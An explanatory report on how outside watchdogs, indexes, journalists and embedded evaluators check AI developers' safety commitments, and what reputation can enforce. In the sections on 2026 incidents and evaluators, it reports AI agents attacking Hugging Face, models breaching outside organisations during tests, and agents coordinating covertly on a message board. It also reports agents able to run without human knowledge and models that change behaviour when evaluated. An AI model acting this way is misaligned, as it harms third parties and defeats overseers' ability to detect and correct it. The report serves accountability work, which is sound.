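# Public monitoring of AI developers' safety commitments: whom it targets and what it can enforce

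## What is being monitored, and who does the monitoring?

Developers of advanced AI models publish safety commitments that state which dangerous abilities they will test a new model for, what protections they will put in place before releasing it, and sometimes what would make them stop altogether. Outside campaigners, academics, journalists and bloggers compare what a company promised with what it did, and publish what they find. They can damage a company's reputation, but they cannot fine it or block a release.

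A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer of what it will or will not do to limit the risks of its models. A monitor is any outside body or person that checks a developer's conduct and publishes the result. A breach allegation is a monitor's claim that a named company has broken a named commitment. Some of these commitments now have legal force, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary.

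### Pledges, frameworks and system cards

Some commitments are pledges to governments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight that several AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what each new model can do. They intended the pledges to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Pledges about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so they don't apply to a new model that is slightly less powerful than that.

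On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 companies that agreed to them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others are Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

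The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. It was to publish all this by the next summit, in France in early 2025, as a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards each level of danger triggers. The companies also made a pause pledge, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold. But the text lets a company change its approach over time if it explains the change publicly, so a company that openly loosens its framework has arguably not broken its commitment to the two governments.

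The promise to publish a framework is among the easiest to check, since the document either exists by the deadline or doesn't. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, named seven signatories without one in early 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Some cases were still hard to judge. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had a draft out in February 2025, but according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late.

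On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, together with Musk, signed an accord with President Trump, the newest pledge to a government. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of capabilities, internal teams that check the safeguards, outside auditors, and a board committee to receive their reports. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding".

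Companies' own frameworks are more specific than any of these pledges. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and counts twelve companies with one by the end of 2025. The three that monitors discuss most are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under all three, the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and must add specified safeguards if the model reaches a specified level. Anthropic's original version also required the company to pause if it could not provide those safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026.

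In its framework, Google commits to new safety evaluations whenever a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". To keep this commitment, Google has to recognise that an update qualifies and then test the updated model, not its predecessor. On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google named as the basis for the new version, had scored 31.1%. The increase is hard to describe as anything but material. When the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that the ones on the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. Outsiders had only Google's word that it had run them. If it did, it may well have kept its commitment, because the clause as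 quoted requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them.

Most of what outsiders see comes from system cards (some companies call them model cards), the reports that developers publish with a model to give its test results and safeguards. The practice stems partly from the sixth White House pledge, which commits companies to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, along with the model's significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Publishing a card therefore keeps one promise, and the card, which the company writes itself, is also the main evidence on whether the company kept its others.

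### The monitors

The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, is the clearest example of a watchdog. It rates how well companies have kept their Seoul promises and runs a dashboard, Watchtower, that records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. In September 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. To comply with the law, OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control, meaning AI systems slipping out of human direction. The Midas Project read the system cards for OpenAI's next three releases, up to the flagship GPT-6 Astra, and alleged that OpenAI had omitted the required assessments.

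The public learned of this largely through the press. Forlini (2026) set out the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, a *Fortune* article written with Beatrice Nolan, and reported that the cards contained no tiers in any category. OpenAI told her it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models against its older Preparedness Framework, which, the Midas Project points out, has no category for loss of control. Investigative reporters have also uncovered practices that companies had not disclosed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

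The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known grading index. It periodically scores a fixed list of companies against the same criteria. For the fourth edition, issued in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks and updated its ratings the same month.

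Academic teams work more slowly and explain their scoring in more detail. Researchers at Stanford and partner institutions have scored companies on the White House pledges, and Stanford has also run an index of model developers' transparency, first published in October 2023. Other researchers score companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025, last revised March 2026) calculates that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51%. That is almost three times the median score, so the typical framework falls far short of practices that other companies already use. Such papers grade the quality of the promises, though, not whether companies keep them.

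Individuals also monitor developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter under the handle thezvi, reads system cards closely and compares announcements with earlier ones. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but pointed out that their access fell short of Altman's pledge. This kind of monitoring depends on one person having the time. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two sites on his own, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, which the Future of Life Institute still cites among the most comprehensive efforts. He last updated them in September 2025, according to the institute.

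Employees are not monitors in the sense above, but monitors depend on what employees disclose. Several have resigned publicly. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on AI chips at Google, left in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes him explaining that he resigned because he thinks AI is already progressing too fast. This criticism applies to the whole industry and includes no allegation of a breach, so departures like his offer limited evidence about whether a company kept a particular promise. Mowshowitz adds that those who speak out tend to be former employees because companies discourage current ones, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission.

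### From a promise to a change of conduct

For reputation to enforce a promise, six things have to happen in order. A company makes the promise, someone observes whether the company keeps it, and the observer publishes the findings. An audience then notices and cares, the company suffers some harm as a result, and it changes its conduct to avoid more. Any of these steps can fail, and one failure is enough to leave the company's conduct unchanged.

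A developer may never publish its safety commitments, or may word them too loosely to be broken. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish full safety frameworks, well over a year after their Seoul deadline. Even a numerical limit can be disputed. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, Gallagher writes, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and defended the release by arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models.

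Outside monitors cannot check whether a company keeps its commitments when the evidence stays inside it. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies, concedes that it cannot independently verify what they tell it and has to make the large assumption that their official reports are truthful. Monitors can also fall behind. Weeks after Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, Mowshowitz apologised in *AI #191* for not yet having reviewed its safety card, saying that life had got in the way.

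A finding does a company no harm if nobody publishes it. People who know of a breach may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company, and Meta actively enforces one, according to the Future of Life Institute. A finding that appears only on a specialist website may have little more effect. Grading indexes have an advantage because letter grades are easy for journalists to report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarised the July results in a few lines, listing which companies rose, fell or failed.

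It is harder to judge whether anyone cares. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from 2024, complained that people discussed which companies had a safety plan but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them. If so, a company could get most of the credit by publishing a plan and would lose little by ignoring it. Public concern has since grown a great deal. In the autumn of 2026 the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to American voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. People can also worry about AI in general without caring whether a system card has the right sections. The audience that matters for a given promise may be much smaller, such as the engineers a company wants to hire or a handful of legislators.

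The harm to the company also has to outweigh what it gains by breaking the promise, which can be very large. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a critical article seems unlikely to do much to counter it.

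A company under pressure to keep a safety commitment can change the commitment instead. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and some of them cite what competitors are doing. A company can't breach a commitment it has withdrawn, so a monitor that looks only for breaches would record an improvement.

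### Good standing, prominence and reputation-sensitivity

Suppose that monitors criticise Anthropic far more often than Mistral. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic has the better reputation, but "reputation" can mean several things, and these lead to different conclusions about what the monitors are doing.

Good standing is a company's reputation for taking safety seriously. Anthropic has this reputation, and Gallagher calls it "the company with the strongest safety reputation" even while criticizing it severely. A company may not deserve its good standing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always fallen short of its image because, from its first policy onwards, it addressed distant catastrophes and neglected the harm its products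 can do now.

Prominence is how widely known and used a company is, whatever people think of its safety record. Meta, for example, received an overall grade of D+ in July, but billions of people use its apps, and it would be famous even if it had never published anything about AI safety. A monitor who wants readers therefore has a reason to write about Meta that is unrelated to good standing.

A company is reputation-sensitive if it could lose staff, customers, investors or political favour through bad publicity, and acts to avoid the loss. The last two steps of the chain require this quality, which shows only in behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. He is withdrawing his support after intense backlash, according to a *New York Times* report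 summarised in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). One of OpenAI's leaders therefore gave way to bad publicity, but the episode is only suggestive about the company, because the money was his own and no safety commitment was at stake. xAI looks less sensitive to its reputation. It had answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for earlier editions of the index, but did not respond in 2026, and its grade fell from D to F. Not responding is what one would expect from a company that does not mind a bad grade, but it is weak evidence of indifference, because there may be a mundane reason for it.

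## What can outsiders see of whether a company keeps its promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to judge, from what companies publish about themselves, whether they keep their promises. It checked the eight pledges of 2023 against the public record of all 16 companies that had signed them by July 2024.

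### Scoring the White House pledges

The pledges don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers had to decide. They borrowed their approach from Stanford's transparency index and split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. The third commitment, for instance, concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. The researchers split this commitment into three indicators, and Anthropic's scores show how they applied them.

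| What the companies promised | What the scorers looked for | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Cybersecurity practices for the weights | 1: Anthropic describes several, such as controls that require two people |
| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme to detect threats from staff | 1: its policy indicates that one exists |
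| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Restricted access to the weights | 0: its policy discusses managing access but does not specifically mention the weights |

Anthropic lost the third point because of an omission in a document. Few people would conclude from that omission that anyone in the company's offices could steal Claude's weights.

Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They accepted only what the companies had deliberately disclosed by 31 December 2024, so leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. They gave a 1 if they found a document good enough to show that the company had met the indicator, and a 0 if they found none.

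The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed at least ten months after the others and had only about five months to publish anything before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% there, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. But their detailed table gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

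None of these zeros shows that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It would have a good reason to say nothing, since a detailed account of its security might help a thief. The researchers accept this, but they point out that for each of the three indicators at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

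A zero is more serious under the commitment on public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. For the other eleven, the missing report comes close to a broken promise, though a company might still answer that its model fell outside the pledge's scope or that the researchers had overlooked a document.

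A high score is also weak evidence that a company keeps its promises. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps and did not subtract for conduct that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking by default, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points.

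The ranking therefore largely measures how well companies document themselves, which gives an advantage to big companies with staff to write such documents. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with commitments like these. Its members may also behave better, but public documents alone can't show whether they do. Small differences in rank mean little. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic depends on a single indicator, and the two scorers at first disagreed on roughly one score in four. The 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to be explained by scoring noise, but part of it may reflect only what Apple had chosen to publish by the end of 2024.

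### Grading the text of a safety framework

Evaluations of safety frameworks measure conduct even less directly, since they grade the promise itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it is willing to accept, for example as economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from a chemical weapon. The scorers rated each criterion from 0 to 100% and marked down phrases such as "we may consider".

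Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and the United Arab Emirates' G42 at 24%. G42's score warrants some caution because all the researchers worked at SaferAI, which, as they disclose, had helped write G42's framework. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The researchers deliberately graded only the companies' frameworks, ignoring system cards and everything else they had published. This was sensible, since a framework is a lasting commitment while a system card may describe something a company did once, and large companies publish far more than small ones. But the choice produces some odd results. Meta (21%) finishes just above Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, which judged the companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework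 contained more explicit promises, such as commitments to model particular threats, and Google had hedged more of its own. xAI received 16% for its framework. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in the framework to share evaluation results, but this omission did not affect the grade.

They acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices will score too low if its document is thin, and that one that promises a lot and does little will score too high. The criteria also don't test whether a promise is any good. A company earns credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The grades can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic earned its 34% for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with the version that dropped its pause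 rule.

Grading the text of commitments still helps anyone who wants to check conduct later. If a company writes that it "may" pause development, no monitor can show that it broke that commitment. Wording like this accounts for much of the low scores, and the researchers conclude that it often makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

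Even a perfect reading of the documents would not have revealed the most serious incidents of 2026. In mid-July somebody attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face therefore knew of the breach before OpenAI knew of its part in it, and monitors learned of both from the companies themselves.

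Anthropic's case took longer to come out. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). No monitor appears to have reported any of these breaches earlier. Nobody outside the company could have asked whether they violated a particular safety commitment until Anthropic disclosed them.

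California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is the plaintiff's allegation, but if the number is even roughly right, outsiders can have known of only a fraction of these incidents as they happened.

Outsiders sometimes find a problem first, when a company's systems leave traces in public. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) reports that researchers discovered 18,000 posts on a German message board by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the board to communicate with one another. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but anyone could read the posts. An agent that misbehaves only on a company's internal servers leaves no public traces.

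### Promises that only insiders can check

Some commitments concern things that outsiders cannot see. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It did not publish the total or how it divided computing power among its teams, so outsiders could not tell whether the team was getting its share.

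Outsiders learned what had happened from people with inside knowledge. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had resigned a few days earlier and had written publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". By the time of the report, OpenAI had disbanded the team. The four years covered by the promise had barely begun, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could keep the promise without the team.

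Insiders who tell outsiders about a company's conduct have a lot to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If that is true, the dismissals may have left monitors with less information, whatever the reason for them.

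### Evaluators whom the company lets in

A company can also choose to give outsiders access. METR has had more of this access than most. In the first half of 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding, that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. Outsiders could not have established this by reading system cards.

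Access doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were asked. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

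After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and published their own analysis in August, the same week as the company's report. OpenAI had originally given them two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these admissions about the agents come from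 the investigators.

In September, Anthropic and Altman pledged to give evaluators the same access as an employee, which was supposed to make the arrangement permanent. By late November, both companies had taken some action on this.

Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator was questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess.

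Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the pledge. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The terms appear in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

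METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how much redactions matter. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the study began before the September pledge and is separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with results between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most persuasive, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepts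 that this makes the work harder for others to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence for themselves. They now have to trust METR rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has much less to gain from a flattering answer.

A second document from the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears more directly on Anthropic's promises. METR's researchers agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She read the study and Anthropic's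 policy as showing that the company had passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" level. Crossing a threshold does not in itself break a promise, but whoever decides whether a model has crossed one also decides which of the framework's duties apply. Without this kind of access, outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone.

OpenAI has signed up four research groups as assessors, each with a different task, as listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look at alignment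 and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

The assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including source code and training data, but they have far less access than employees. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect its security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If other employees approach the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and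 that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that conversations with staff matter because "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and leaves out Altman's stronger pledge. He thinks the company may well have met the accord. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still meet the pledge. Unusually, outsiders can clearly see the shortfall against the pledge, because the assessors published the terms of their own access.

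Even full access would leave some things hidden. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, a problem that access to the weights and training logs does not solve. Greenblatt has acknowledged that the field lacks good approaches for understanding what many agents are doing when they work together. An evaluator with an employee's access can see at most what employees see, and in July OpenAI's employees took about a week to realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face were their own.

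## How do monitors choose which companies to examine?

No monitor has time to check every promise by every developer, and few will ever get the access that METR has at Anthropic. Most read public documents and must choose which ones are worth the effort. Some list companies in advance and ask the same questions of each. Others start from a single case that looks wrong.

A monitor's choice of companies affects what readers can conclude from its findings. If it examines sixteen companies and faults ten, readers can compare those ten with the six it did not fault. A single allegation against one company doesn't show how many others would have failed the same check.

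### Working through a list

For its Seoul Commitment Tracker, The Midas Project (2025) selected all sixteen companies that had signed the commitment at Seoul. It announced its findings nine days after the companies' deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. It also found all the risk thresholds vague and incomplete, even OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

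Jimmy Pham, the group's program manager, said that governments and civil society should keep companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep. On that view, monitors should examine the signatories because they took the credit for signing. Using the list of signatories also limits favouritism in choosing companies. The list includes IBM, Samsung and Naver, which few critics of AI would have thought to examine. But a company can stay off the list by not signing. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, so the tracker does not cover them.

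The Future of Life Institute picks the companies for its AI Safety Index itself, mainly by how capable their models are. It looks for developers that have released the most capable models available, or that did so in the past and are still investing heavily. For the Summer 2026 edition, it consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

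DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute made its selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence. Mistral is new to the list, and the rule about continents probably helped it qualify. The list grew from six companies in the first edition in 2024 to eight in December 2025, as Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

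Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed at Seoul. The index omits the other nine Seoul signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon. Both sell AI to a great many customers, but the institute selects companies by the strength of their own models, not by how many people they reach. A developer of middling models can therefore break a safety commitment without affecting the index.

The institute grades each company on 37 indicators, in six domains.

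| Domain | Number of indicators | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent testers get meaningful access before release |
| Current harms | 9 | How the company responded to serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company has set measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company monitors the models it uses internally |
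| Governance and accountability | 4 | The quality of its whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it has kept the Seoul commitments |

Only some of the grading criteria concern promises, so a company could keep all its commitments and still get a poor grade. Other criteria include scores on safety benchmarks and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

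The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also emailed a 35-question survey to the nine companies on 20 April, and five answered. This year's survey asked for more detail about the outside evaluators that companies use, including any financial ties. For the Chinese companies, the staff added a summary of Chinese regulation so that reviewers would not judge them by American and European habits of public disclosure. The edition came out in July, but because of the cut-off date its grades do not take account of two events that month. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins.

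Seven outside experts then graded the companies as volunteers. They chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade. If reviewers weight the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety counts for about 4% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing for less than 2%. So a company's compliance with the Seoul commitments, on which the Midas Project built its whole tracker, makes little difference to its overall grade.

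The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before, which some people would consider a conflict. OpenAI still came second, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether Revanur's were harsher than the other reviewers'.

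Lists that draw on the same evidence can also miss the same weaknesses. The institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, which publishes its own ratings, for its domain on safety frameworks, though the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. If SaferAI overlooks a weakness in a framework, the institute may well overlook it too, and the two results will look as if they independently confirm each other.

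### Following up a suspicion

The Midas Project also works case by case. Besides the tracker, it has produced The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on one company's history. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but it did not publish the same check on every developer the law covers.

That accusation was unusually easy to investigate because OpenAI had been so specific. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report on the dispute, lists the four categories in which OpenAI had said it would assign each new model a risk tier: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. On the Midas Project's reading, the three disputed releases should have had twelve tiers in total, and anyone could check the system cards for them. OpenAI answers that the document in which it promised the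 tiers explains how its existing practices fit regulatory requirements.

A monitor may still object when a company keeps a precise promise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades only OpenAI, checks the company against an agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. One term gave the nonprofit that controls OpenAI a year to appoint another director who does not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, some weeks before the deadline. The website concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", since only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board. OpenAI did not breach the agreement, though this may be a fair criticism of its terms.

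Companies draw monitors' attention when they publish new documents. On 17 May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher behind AI Lab Watch, posted about the safety framework that Google DeepMind had just published. By the next day, according to a list of his posts, he had published a critique calling it "weak and unambitious". Developers that had not published a framework had nothing for him to review that week. He responded similarly the following year when OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, calling the new version "clearly better" but also "totally inadequate" in *AI Lab Watch*.

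Some cases come from insiders. People familiar with the work of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI told *Fortune* how little computing power the company gave the team, which outsiders would not otherwise have known. Monitors who depend on such sources will find most of their cases at companies whose employees are willing to talk, which may not be the ones with the most to hide.

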